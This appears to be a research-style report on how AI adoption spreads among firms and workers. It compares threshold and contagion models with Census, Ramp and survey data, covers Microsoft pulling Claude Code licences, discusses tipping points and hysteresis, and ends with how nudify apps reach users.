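Requiring every approver in a firm to agree can turn a market where adoption spreads easily into one where it barely spreads. Suppose each approver's threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, independently of the others. If a share *r* of firms has adopted, a firm with one approver is ready with probability *r*, but a firm with *n* approvers is ready with probability *r*ⁿ. If a share *s* of firms adopts at the start, adoption stops at the lowest level where *r* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*r*ⁿ.

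| Firms that adopt at the start | Final adoption, one approver | Two approvers | Three approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 11% | 10% |
| 25% | 100% | 33% | 26% |
| 40% | 100% | 67% | 46% |

With two approvers, this is the *x*² rule that Ishikawa and Fontanari studied. With three, an initial 10% of firms brings in almost no other firms. The difference would be smaller if approvers in the same firm tended to agree, and it would disappear if they always did.

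Final approval can also cause a sudden rise in use. Suppose 400 of a company's 1,000 employees want to use an agent but cannot until the legal department agrees. When it does, use may go from zero to 40% within days. These employees may then persuade others, but the first rise comes from people who already wanted the agent. Adoption dates would show this, because people in unconnected teams would all start just after the approval.

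### How Microsoft ended a popular tool

The same authority can also reverse adoption, as it did at Microsoft. The company gave thousands of employees access to Claude Code in December 2025. According to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s quiet Claude Code retreat and the real cost of enterprise AI*, the tool had spread to non-technical staff by spring. Microsoft then began cancelling most licences in the division that makes Windows, Microsoft 365 and Surface devices, and told engineers there to switch to Copilot CLI by 30 June 2026.

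The threshold model would not predict from users' behavior that Microsoft would pull their Claude Code licenses. The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses* reports that Copilot CLI was less popular inside Microsoft and still lacked some of Claude Code's features. Microsoft's official reason was to consolidate its tools, while The Decoder's sources said that saving money before the end of the financial year was a major reason.

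If cost did drive the decision, the tool's popularity contributed to the reversal. *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem* (Angelo, 2026) suggests that the scale of use prompted it. Uber had a similar problem and used up its 2026 AI coding budget in four months. The Next Web reports that the share of its roughly 5,000 engineers using Claude Code rose from 32% to 84%, and that individual engineers were spending $500 to $2,000 a month. If every user spent amounts in that range, monthly costs would have risen from $0.8–3.2 million to $2.1–8.4 million.

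Each new user may encourage colleagues to adopt, but also adds to a bill that someone else has to pay. Like macro-level reinforcement, this cost depends on the company's total use, but it discourages adoption. It is easy to miss because it may not influence anyone's choice until the budget runs out, and may then affect everyone at once.

Kanchwala reports in *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool* that Microsoft cut its planned $1 billion annual spending on Anthropic's technology by a third, and that the number of Claude Code users at Meta fell from about 60,000 to 30,000. Bao, writing in Chinese for Wallstreetcn, adds that Meta had laid off about 10% of its 78,000 employees. Even if all of them had used Claude Code, the layoffs would explain only about a quarter of the fall. More than 30,000 people at Meta were using its in-house coding tool, so many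 employees probably switched tools rather than giving up on AI.

What counts as abandonment also depends on whether researchers measure use of a program or of the model behind it. TechRadar's *Microsoft may discontinue Claude Code internally* notes that Claude models would remain available inside Copilot CLI, so an engineer could stop using Claude Code and keep using the same model there.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues ended their data before Microsoft moved engineers to Copilot CLI, because those engineers would have looked like people who had chosen it. Many of their coworkers would have switched in the same weeks, so the data could have shown strong peer influence even though Microsoft had made the decision.

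## Do adoption figures show cascades, and where does adoption stall?

In October 2026, about a quarter of American firms said they used AI, and more than half of the businesses in one large set of payment records paid for it. Earlier that year, nearly nine in ten respondents to a global survey said their organisation used AI regularly. These figures can all be right because they count different things.

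The lowest figure comes from the Census Bureau, which asks US firms every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that each survey goes to 200,000 businesses out of a sample of 1.2 million, so each firm in the sample receives it once every 12 weeks. According to Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, so the national figure mostly describes very small businesses.

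The payment records come from Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and bill payment. Ramp counts a business as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product or service. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that this measure misses free tools and AI features inside other software. It also includes subscriptions that nobody uses. Ramp has more than 85,000 customers, but they are not a random sample of American businesses.

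McKinsey's global survey had 1,719 respondents from 97 countries, and 36% of them worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*).

| What counts as adoption | Latest figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 25.0% | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 |
| The same for firms with 250 or more employees, averaged over six surveys | 40.7% | To 4 October 2026 |
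| US businesses in the payment records that paid for AI that month | 56.8% | October 2026 |
| US workers who have used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks | 55% | March 2026 |
| Share of US workers employed by firms whose executives report AI use | 78% | November 2025 |
| Respondents worldwide whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% | May–June 2026 |

The figure for workers comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). The 78% comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives that gives large employers more weight. Suppose an economy has 100 firms with ten employees each and one firm with 1,000. If 20 of the small firms and the large one use AI, 21% of firms have adopted it, but those firms employ 60% of all workers.

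Bloomberg Government's *AI Business Boom Includes Performance Woes, Stanford Index Shows* (2026) puts the share of organisations using AI at 88% in 2025, up ten points in a year. That share can rise by at most 12 more points, so its growth must soon slow, even if people inside those organisations are using AI much more.

### A new question that looked like a jump

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to "any of its business functions". Under the old wording, adoption rose by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025, to a little under 10%. In the first survey with the new wording, adoption was 17.3%.

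When the two series are joined, reported adoption nearly doubles in about six weeks, mainly because firms that already used AI changed their answers. The rise could be mistaken for the jump that a threshold model can produce. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's explanation that some respondents had said no although they used AI in hiring, accounting or project management. Allen's figures imply that reported use rose from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing and from about 23% to 33% in professional services. The proportional rise was larger in manufacturing, probably because a factory that used AI only in its office had good reason to say no to the old question.

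Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists every national result since then. Adoption rose from 17.3% in the two weeks to 16 November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, and never by more than 1.1 points between consecutive surveys. An executive order then required the Bureau to change its wording again, and it now asks about "Super Intelligence", adding that this was formerly called AI. The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%. The brief fall may be real, or the new name may have confused some respondents.

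### Stalls that did not last

In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". It used the Census data, averaged over six surveys at a time. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the average peaked at around 14% in July and fell to around 12% by the end of August.

Willison redrew the chart in November 2026. Under the new wording, the average for these large firms was around 30% in February 2026 and 40.7% by October, so the fall in 2025 clearly wasn't the start of a lasting decline. But these figures don't prove that the fall was an error. Some large firms may have stopped using AI in production that summer, and the question changed too soon afterwards for the old series to show a recovery.

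The two-point fall may have been little more than chance. Allen's figures imply that only about 440 firms of this size answered each survey in late 2025. At that sample size, with adoption around 13%, sampling error alone could move a single survey's result by about three points in either direction and an average of six by about 1.3 points, so two separate averages could easily differ by 1.8 points. The fall was slightly larger than that, but the chart had lines for seven sizes of firm, and one line in seven will often dip by chance.

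The payment data have also given false signs of a stall. In June 2025, *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* (Mousicos, 2025) reported that adoption among Ramp's customers seemed to be levelling off after ten months of growth. But it was still rising in October, when it reached 44.8%, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*. The next month, Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported that adoption was unchanged at about 45%, but in December it rose to 46.6%, the largest monthly increase since April. By October 2026 it had reached 56.8%, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026).

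The flat month also concealed movement. Adoption fell slightly in finance and technology but rose in retail, construction and manufacturing.

In the Census series, adoption paused for longer. In the two weeks to 8 February 2026, 17.5% of firms used AI, almost exactly the same share as 12 weeks earlier. The share rose by seven percentage points over the following eight months.

The two sources can also differ on whether adoption paused. TechInformed reported that 56% of Ramp's businesses paid for AI in July 2026, while Ramp's index gives 55.2% for August and 55.9% for September. These figures look flat, but the Census figure rose from 21.5% to 24.6% over roughly the same period. Ramp's sample grew from about 70,000 businesses to more than 85,000, so the July figure may not be comparable with the later ones. Many of the new users in the Census survey may also have had free tools.

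### Why the shape of the curve is not enough

Contagion can produce an S-shaped adoption curve because adoption speeds up as adopters become more common and slows as non-adopters run out. Falling costs can produce nearly the same curve even when firms ignore each other.

Suppose each firm adopts AI once the benefit exceeds the cost. The annual benefit per employee is normally distributed across firms, with an average of $500 and a standard deviation of $200. The cost starts at $900 and falls by $100 a year. The table compares this model with a simple contagion, in which firms adopt only because other firms persuade them. The rate of persuasion was chosen to give a similar adoption curve.

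| Year | Falling cost, no influence | Simple contagion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 3% |
| 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 16% | 15% |
| 3 | 31% | 30% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 69% | 70% |
| 6 | 84% | 85% |
| 7 | 93% | 93% |
| 8 | 98% | 97% |

The two columns never differ by more than about one percentage point, which is less than the sampling error in many surveys.

A threshold model can match the falling-cost column exactly. In Granovetter's model, if 2.3% of firms have a threshold of zero, another 4.4% have thresholds between zero and 2.3%, another 9.2% have thresholds between 2.3% and 6.7%, and so on, and each step takes a year, then adoption goes from 2.3% to 6.7% to 15.9%. The same method works for any series that keeps rising, so a good fit is evidence for thresholds only if researchers have measured them separately.

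Better models have much the same effect as lower costs. Suppose the cost stays at $600 for two years and then a new model raises every firm's benefit by $100. Adoption stays at 31% and then jumps to 50%. No firm has influenced another, even though the plateau looks like a stall and the rise looks like a cascade. When the cost was still $900, the same improvement would have raised adoption only from 2% to 7%, because few firms were close to finding AI worthwhile.

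Both costs and models have changed quickly. Kharazian reports that the average price per million tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, fell by 21% in one month in autumn 2026. Garbers and Gregory (2026), in *The Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence Across Firms*, found that the share of European firms active in AI rose from 1% in 2016 to 12% in 2024, with growth markedly faster after 2022. ChatGPT launched in late 2022, so a much better product is an obvious explanation for the acceleration, although firms may have added to it by influencing one another.

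A bend in the adoption curve is also weak evidence of a cascade. Poleg's *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* fits two straight lines to the old Census series and finds that growth steepened from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around August 2024. Poleg treats the result as exploratory because the method tries many dates and keeps the one that fits best. The method would pick a date even if growth had accelerated gradually.

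Smooth growth doesn't rule out cascades, though. Suppose a country has 100 separate markets of equal size, and each month adoption jumps from 10% to 90% in a different one. National adoption would then rise by a steady 0.8 points a month, close to the 0.7-point monthly rise in the Census figure. We can't tell from the national series whether adoption is jumping like this within particular industries or towns.

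### Data that could tell the explanations apart

Researchers would learn more by following individual firms. According to Allen, each firm in the Census sample receives four or five surveys over a year. The Bureau could link each firm's answers to count how many firms start using AI and how many stop. A flat total would fit a blocked cascade if no firms started or stopped, but would point to poor retention if 3% started and 3% stopped.

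Payment records could do this over a longer period. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) tracks small businesses' payments to AI services from 2019 to 2025. A bank could also use its records to see which businesses pay each other, and so roughly map the ties between suppliers and customers. Researchers could then compare firms that faced the same prices in the same week but had different numbers of contacts that had adopted AI.

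The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. If an unforeseen cascade were under way, adoption should exceed these plans, because firms would be reacting to adopters they hadn't expected. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and by the end of June adoption had risen about as expected. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By 1 November, 25% were using it. Adoption has therefore exceeded plans slightly at most, and an unexpected price cut could explain that as well as a cascade could.

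### Small firms and low-use sectors

The Census Bureau found that AI use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees, but did not change significantly among smaller ones. The apparent stall among smaller firms was probably temporary. Less than 20% of firms with one to four employees used AI in May, but their average over the six surveys to early October was 23.3%.

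That was slightly higher than the figures for firms with five to nine employees (21.1%) and ten to 19 (22.1%), so small size alone does not explain low adoption. Allen notes that young firms tend to be active users and are also more likely to be small. Limited financing may hold back some other small firms. The OECD says that smaller firms face stronger financing constraints in Slovenia, where only 18% of small firms use AI. The threshold model could explain a gap between small and large firms if small firms had fewer contacts who use AI, but these figures do not measure contacts.

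The differences between sectors are larger. In May 2026, about 40% of US firms in the information sector and 34% in finance and insurance used AI, compared with 14% in retail. Only about 17% of retailers expected to be using it within six months.

Regulation doesn't explain this ranking well. Finance is among the most heavily regulated sectors and has one of the highest rates of use. Health care and social assistance, also heavily regulated, had a 27.6% rate of use in early October, three percentage points above the national average. Regulation could still limit what firms in these sectors use AI for. Within health care, nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services, which suggests the kind of work matters.

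Many firms that don't plan to adopt AI say they have no use for it. In early 2026, the Census Bureau completed a special set of questions about AI, and the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* breaks down the state's answers. The figures below cover businesses that were not planning to adopt AI, and respondents could give more than one reason.

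| Reason for not planning to use AI | Share of these businesses |
|---|---|
| Not applicable to the business | 63% |
| Lack of knowledge | 22% |
| Privacy or security | 22% |
| Technology not mature enough | 13% |
| Too expensive | 7% |
| Lack of skilled staff | 6% |

If the 63% are right that they have no use for AI, they are like the immune people in a threshold model. But some may be wrong, since a plumber who has never seen AI prepare a quote may not know that it can. If so, fewer firms should say they have no use for AI as similar businesses adopt it, and repeated surveys of the same firms could test this. If the answer stays just as common in towns where half the plumbers use AI, lack of a use is the better explanation.

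Low adoption also doesn't mean that adoption has stalled. In Ramp's data, adoption rose in September 2026 by 1.9 points in construction and 1.6 points in retail, two sectors with low adoption, but hardly changed in the information sector, which led and was already at about 80%.

### Skills and data

Only 6% of the North Carolina businesses mentioned skilled staff, which is surprising because Garbers and Gregory identify workforce skills as a key driver of adoption in Europe. One explanation is that a firm discovers what skills it lacks only once it tries to use AI, so a business that sees no use for AI has no reason to worry about whether its staff could run it.

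Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026), in *Who Adopts AI?*, found a similar difference between adopting AI and using it widely. They linked surveys of Danish firms in 2023 and 2024 to official records of those firms' employees in 2022, before the adoption they were trying to explain. Firms with more graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics were more likely to use technologies such as machine learning, while firms with more graduates in other subjects were more likely to use generative AI. But among firms that had adopted AI, the mix of employees was a weak predictor of how many AI technologies they used. Firm size and digital maturity (how far a firm already relied on digital technology) were better predictors.

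These are associations, and Pulito and colleagues did not test whether firms influence each other. But the associations provide a rival explanation for clusters of adopters. Firms in the same city or industry often recruit the same kinds of graduates, so they could all adopt AI at about the same time without copying each other.

### Shallow use inside adopting firms

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms that use AI use it in no more than three of the 15 business functions the Census Bureau asks about. It lists sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%), and IT (41%) as the most common, and distribution, production and sourcing among the least common.

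Differences in the work are a simpler explanation than a threshold model for most of the gap in AI adoption between marketing and warehouse staff. Writing and editing are the most common uses of generative AI at work, and marketing staff do both all day, while warehouse staff move goods. A threshold model could instead treat departments like Morris's cohesive groups. Warehouse staff mostly have ties to each other, so they might not adopt AI however popular it becomes in marketing.

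Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing departments that do similar work but have different ties to adopters. For example, if accountants who sit with a marketing team that already uses AI adopt it much sooner than accountants at another site, differences in the work are unlikely to be the reason.

Firms have also changed little to support AI. In North Carolina, 63% of the businesses that used it had made no operational changes for it in the previous six months. Only 16% had introduced new workflows, and 16% had trained existing staff. A firm can let its employees use a chatbot without such changes, but it would struggle to put AI into a production line.

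AI spending by department can change quickly, at least in a few firms. Kharazian found that customer support accounted for 13.3% of classified AI spending in October 2026, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian also reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, so a handful of large firms automating their help desks could have produced much of the increase without a cascade.

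The time people spend with AI is also limited. In the Atlanta survey from November 2025, 35% of executives said they used it for up to an hour a week, and another 29% for one to five hours. In the euro area, the ECB found that more than 70% of firms used AI in late 2025 but only 7% used it intensively. Spending is uneven too. In October 2026, the median business paying for AI in Ramp's data spent $16.32 per employee per month, and the top 1% spent about $10,200.

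A threshold for first use can't explain light use, but heavy use could have its own threshold. For example, a firm might rebuild its work around AI only after seeing several competitors succeed. Kharazian notes that the firms that spend most are mainly technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital. They may learn from each other, but their spending could also reflect similar work and investors willing to pay for AI.

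So far, other firms would have few visible successes to follow. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to Pulito and colleagues, 69% of the firms used AI, but more than 90% reported no material effect on employment or productivity. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with some positive effect on profit. A firm will therefore often see that its competitors use AI without seeing that it helps them. This could encourage the firm to try AI but give it little reason to go further.

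### Employees who hold out

Individual workers can decline to use AI even where their employer provides it. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* gives more results from the February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 American employees mentioned in the first section. The most useful comparison is between people who never use the AI available to them and those who use it infrequently.

| Reason, where AI is available | Non-users | Infrequent users |
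|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working as they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Ethically opposed to AI | 43% | 25% |
| Do not believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

Many non-users worry about privacy, but almost as many users do too, so it probably isn't what keeps most non-users away. Ethical opposition and doubts about usefulness differ more between users and non-users, though only the doubts seem likely to fade as more colleagues adopt AI.

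The most common reason people give for not using AI, that they prefer their current way of working, is also the hardest to interpret. They may be waiting for colleagues to make AI seem normal, or they may be good at the job without it. A researcher could look at whether people who give this reason start using AI after moving to a team where most people use it.

Fit with existing systems seems to matter a great deal. Among employees who strongly agreed that AI integrated well with their systems and processes, 88% used it at least a few times a week, compared with 55% of the rest. Managers' active support was associated with a similar gap, 78% to 44%. Frequent users may give more favourable answers because they have learned to make the tools work, so these gaps probably overstate how much use would rise with better integration or a more supportive manager.

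### Agents that keep office hours

Agents can in principle work without anyone supervising them. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) looked for signs of such unattended work in the timing of businesses' AI use. If agents worked around the clock, each day of the week would account for about 14% of AI use. Sunday's share was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and fell to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as its share of ordinary card transactions (6.5%). Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

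This is good evidence that agents working without supervision are not yet a large part of business use, but it doesn't show that agent deployment has stalled. If total use had tripled over those three quarters, Sunday use would have nearly doubled even though its share fell. Such growth is plausible, since token use by Ramp's customers rose 37% in four weeks in autumn 2026. Weekday use would also include an agent that an engineer starts on Tuesday morning and that works alone until the evening, or one that answers customers' questions while the customers are at work.

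Adoption can also stall when pilots never lead to wide deployment. The Capgemini survey mentioned earlier found that very few large organisations had fully scaled their agents. Besides the approval, cost and reliability problems already discussed, a firm might be waiting until enough similar firms have deployed agents. The best way to tell is to see what prompted its pilot to expand. Influence from other firms is a likely cause if pilots at several firms expand soon after a competitor's success becomes public, but not if each expands after the firm has repaired its own data.

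### When abandonment sets the ceiling

Adoption can also level off because firms stop using AI as fast as others start. *Beyond the Hype*, from the University of Economics in Bratislava, describes a model based on 816 Slovak firms. The model sorts firms into non-adopters, planners (who are preparing or piloting AI) and adopters. The paper calls the move from non-adopter to planner "activation" and the move from planner to adopter "conversion".

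In the model, 5% of adopters give up AI each year, an assumption based on European economic data. Adoption then settles at between 72% and 88% of firms, depending on economic conditions. The model also has a "pilot trap", in which firms remain planners for long periods.

A simplified version shows how the ceiling arises. Suppose a share *a* of non-adopters become planners each year, a share *c* of planners become adopters, and a share *d* of adopters give up and become non-adopters again. Once the numbers stop changing, equally many firms must make each of these moves every year. The long-run share of adopters is then

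1/(1 + *d*/*a* + *d*/*c*).

The table uses illustrative rates, not the Slovak estimates.

| Change | Activation (*a*) | Conversion (*c*) | Abandonment (*d*) | Long-run adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 25% | 5% | 69% |
| Activation doubles | 40% | 25% | 5% | 75% |
| Conversion doubles | 20% | 50% | 5% | 74% |
| Abandonment halves | 20% | 25% | 2.5% | 82% |

Halving abandonment has the largest effect because it helps regardless of how firms came to adopt AI. The Slovak researchers likewise found that keeping firms using AI can raise long-run adoption more than persuading new ones to start pilots. Their ceiling depends on the 5% figure, which they did not measure in the Slovak firms, so it is more useful for showing how abandonment can limit adoption than for predicting where adoption in Slovakia will stop.

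In the simplified version, adoption stops at 69% even though no firm influences any other. At any time, about 14% of firms are planning to adopt and 17% have no plans. From outside, this looks the same as a stalled cascade. But if a subsidy raised adoption to 75% for a year and then ended, adoption would drift back towards 69%. In a threshold model with permanent adoption, the extra adopters would remain and might lead many more firms to adopt.

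## Could a tipping point in AI adoption be foreseen, steered or reversed?

Regulators and safety teams often learn what can go wrong with a service by watching its early users, and a jump in adoption would leave them little time to do so. If each round in the four-tie network lasted a week and the seed were 12%, an authority that waited until half the population used a harmful service would have about ten weeks before nearly everyone did. During the earlier plateau, adoption might seem to have reached its limit.

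### Why warning signs are hard to read

Near a critical point, small bursts of adoption grow larger and take longer to fade. Suppose adoption in the four-tie network has stopped, and a few more people then adopt after a demonstration. As before, each new adoption leads to three more exposures, in which someone sees a contact adopt.

| Seed | Further exposures caused by each exposure | Average length of a chain (exposures) | Exposures five rounds later, per 100 at the start |
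|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.32 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 4 | 24 |
| 11% | 0.93 | 14 | 68 |

Scientists call this slower fading "critical slowing down". In a series of adoption figures, it should appear as larger swings and higher autocorrelation, meaning that each figure more closely resembles the one before.

The signal is hard to measure because it comes from a few long chains. At a seed of 11%, about 69% of exposures lead to nothing, compared with 75% at 10%. If a company recorded 20 chains at a seed of 11%, the standard error of their average length would be about 16 exposures, more than the average itself. With 500 chains, it would still be about three.

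Chains of adoptions can also lengthen when no jump is coming. In the crowd with the *x*² rule, each extra adoption triggers 0.2 others at a seed of 10% and 0.8 at a seed of 40%, yet final adoption rises smoothly as the seed grows.

A plateau is also hard to interpret, because a second wave may or may not follow. Complexity Science Hub quotes Korbel as saying that once a system has passed a mixed-order tipping point, there are "no reliable indicators of exactly when" the shift will happen. There is also no obvious place to look for signs of it, because with long-range ties the changes build up everywhere at once, as in the failures that Xue and colleagues simulated.

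Data on AI adoption are poorly suited to this kind of analysis. The Census Bureau's question about AI in any business function produced about 24 national results before the wording changed again. With only 12 results in each half of the series, measured autocorrelation could easily rise from 0.4 to 0.7 by chance. New models and price cuts also cause swings unrelated to a critical point.

Some tipping points give little or no warning, even in good data. *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics* (2024) tested four early warning signals in two simulated scenarios where the shift came without critical slowing down, and none was reliable. A supplier could cause such a shift by suddenly switching on a feature for all its customers.

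In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) studied a slow system that tips and then pushes a faster one over its own tipping point. Warning of the faster system's tipping typically comes only about as far ahead as the slow system takes to tip, however long the pressure had been building. For example, if costs fall for years and suppliers then switch from chatbots to agents within three months, their customers might get about three months' warning.

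Evidence from outside simulations is also discouraging. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that the signal did not give useful warning of honey bee colony collapse, even though temperature is much easier to measure continuously than AI adoption.

A more direct approach would be to count the people who are close to adopting. In the four-tie network, 20% of people outside the seed need just one more adopting contact when the seed is 5%, and 39% do when the seed is 10%. A company could ask non-users how many colleagues they see using a tool and whether one more would change their mind. People may misjudge their own thresholds, but their answers would at least be about the mechanism that is supposed to cause the jump.

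### Four ways to steer adoption

An authority or company that can't predict a tipping point may still influence whether adoption ends up above or below it. The methods below rely on very different assumptions.

| Method | What must be true for it to work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Placing early adopters | People respond to their own contacts, and a few more adopters can start a cascade | The early adopters quit, or their contacts need more reinforcement |
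| Publishing the true adoption rate | People underestimate it, and the true rate is above some holdouts' thresholds | The true rate is still too low to persuade anyone |
| Changing a default | The supplier reaches many people, and they keep using what it gives them | People ignore or switch off the feature |
| Restricting supply | A few suppliers control access, and substitutes are hard to find | Users move to another service |

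Choosing where to place early adopters depends most heavily on the details of the network. In the simulation of 1,000 firms, the best positions changed with the number of successful adopters each firm needed to see before adopting. Someone who knows neither the ties nor the thresholds could easily choose the wrong early adopters.

Publishing adoption rates needs less information, and the experiments on firms' beliefs suggest that most firms underestimate how many of their peers use AI. But if the holdouts believe that 10% of similar firms use AI, the true figure is 25%, and their thresholds are all above 30%, correcting their belief won't change any of their decisions. If the service is harmful, publishing a high figure could make using it look normal.

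Defaults and supply restrictions can work even if people don't influence each other, so they are safer choices when the evidence for thresholds is weak, provided that somebody controls access. They can also interact with thresholds, as when a more prominent button attracts just enough early users to start a cascade. Restricting supply before a cascade may take much less effort than after one.

### Why undoing the cause may not undo adoption

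Min and San Miguel (2018), in *Competing contagion processes*, show how a service can look confined to a minority before its adoption jumps. In their model, some people adopt after one successful exposure, while the rest need several. Each new adopter tries once to pass adoption on to each contact, and every attempt has the same chance of success.

In one example, people in a random network have ten ties on average. Of these people, 20% need one successful exposure to adopt and 80% need four. A typical adopter therefore has about two easily persuaded contacts. Adoption begins to spread from a tiny seed when the chance that each exposure succeeds passes 50%, because each adopter then converts about one of those contacts on average.

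As the chance of success rises further, final adoption grows gradually to about 18%, mostly among the easily persuaded, then jumps to about 92% when the chance reaches 72.3%. Min and San Miguel call this a double transition, a continuous one followed by a discontinuous one. The jump is mixed-order, with square-root scaling just below it. The jump disappears if fewer than about 71% of people need four exposures.

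Adoption is permanent in that model, so it can't show what happens when conditions are reversed. *Double transitions and hysteresis in heterogeneous contagion processes* (Kook, Choi and Min, 2021) lets people drop out. In each step, each pair of contacts meets with a given probability, and people stay adopters only if they again meet enough other adopters. The table applies the paper's equations to a random network with an average of ten ties per person, where 20% of people need to meet at least one adopter and the other 80% at least five.

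| Chance that two contacts meet in a step | Final adoption, starting near zero | Final adoption, starting near 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 14% | 14% |
| 75% | 17% | 84% |
| 80% | 19% | 89% |
| 90% | 95% | 95% |

If meetings slowly become more frequent, adoption stays low until the chance of a meeting reaches about 85%, then jumps from about a quarter of people to more than nine in ten. If meetings then become rarer, adoption stays high until the chance falls to about 70%. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. If an authority pushed the chance back from 86% to 84%, adoption would barely change, even though meetings would be as rare as they were before the jump.

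Kook and colleagues attribute the effect to the network's densely connected core. Before the jump, people there keep each other from adopting, but once they have adopted, they have enough adopting contacts to continue.

Between the two critical points, a temporary intervention can have a permanent effect if it is large enough. Suppose the chance of meeting is 80% and adoption is at 89%. If a short ban removes users at random until adoption is down to 30%, adoption keeps falling after the ban ends and settles at 19%. If the ban leaves adoption at 45%, it climbs back to 89%. By the same calculation, a launch with a random starting group of 30% would be too small to reach 89%, but one of 45% would be large enough.

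Real users don't reconsider a tool at every step, so these percentages are not estimates for AI. Someone who finds an agent useful may keep it even if no colleague does. Lost skills, long contracts and work processes designed around an agent could also make adoption hard to reverse, even without a threshold.

### A model of AI booms and busts

Use of AI could also fall because the market behind it collapses. Roman and Bertolotti modelled how this might lead to a new "AI winter", a period when funding and interest dry up. Their model follows related technologies rather than people or firms, and has no adoption thresholds. Each technology has a supply *x*, a demand *y*, an investment level *z* and a market capacity *u*, which change at these rates:

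- Supply: *bz* − *dx*
- Demand: *ry*(1 − *y*/*u*) − *αxy*
- Investment: *αxy* − *cz*
- Capacity: *σ* multiplied by the amount by which demand for related technologies exceeds *y*, or zero if it doesn't

Supply meeting demand, represented by the term *αxy*, uses up demand and attracts investment. That investment creates more supply, which can keep growing after demand has started to fall. Demand then crashes, investment dries up, and the cycle starts again once demand recovers. Growth in related technologies raises capacity, so demand recovers faster and the next boom is generally larger.

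With *α* at 0.001, the simulated market settled down when the diffusion rate *σ* was 0.001, but when *σ* was 0.005 it went through irregular booms and busts until demand collapsed to zero. Two runs at the higher rate that began with almost identical demand soon diverged, so even someone with the right equations would struggle to predict when a bust would come. Networks dominated by a few highly connected technologies became unstable at lower rates of investment or diffusion.

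Roman and Bertolotti chose these values to illustrate the model's behaviour and did not calibrate them to AI. They gave every technology the same rates, and capacity can never shrink in their model, which helps to keep the booms growing. The main support from real data is that the simulated cycles look like transactions in non-fungible tokens, a type of digital collectible, but many other models could produce a similar shape.

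They recommend slower investment, open standards and public research funding during downturns. They also recommend more diffusion between technologies. This fits their simpler model, which leaves out investment and in which diffusion prolongs growth, but in the full model faster diffusion can cause the booms and busts. They argue that open standards would also spread links more evenly, which makes the market more stable, but they did not test whether this would outweigh the effect of faster diffusion.

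### How apps that fake nude images reach users

"Nudify" apps use AI to make fake nude or sexual images of real people, mostly women and girls, without their consent. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a report that such images have affected about 600 students at nearly 90 schools worldwide. Researchers have also documented how the apps reach users, so the apps are a useful test of whether thresholds explain the spread of a harmful AI service.

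One route to AI services is through other users. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) analysed 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities between June and November 2025. Of the 1,543 users who mentioned a nudify app, 66% also posted a referral link, which could earn them free credits. Promoters posted such links only 2.4 times on average, so the promotion came from many occasional posters rather than a few influential ones.

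Medeiros and colleagues identified 71 named users on the forum 4chan who began posting fake images after taking part in other ways. Of these, 40 had previously interacted with people who shared tools or instructions. This suggests that personal help matters, but the researchers don't report how many users had similar interactions and never made images. More than 95% of posts were anonymous, so the named users may also be unusual.

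Large companies provide other routes to nudify apps. Ding and colleagues describe an audit in which searches on Google, Yahoo and Bing led to these apps within the first 20 results. They also cite a study of 34 providers that drew more than 24 million visitors in September 2023, helped by advertising and referral links on social media. In another audit, Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of 85 nudify websites.

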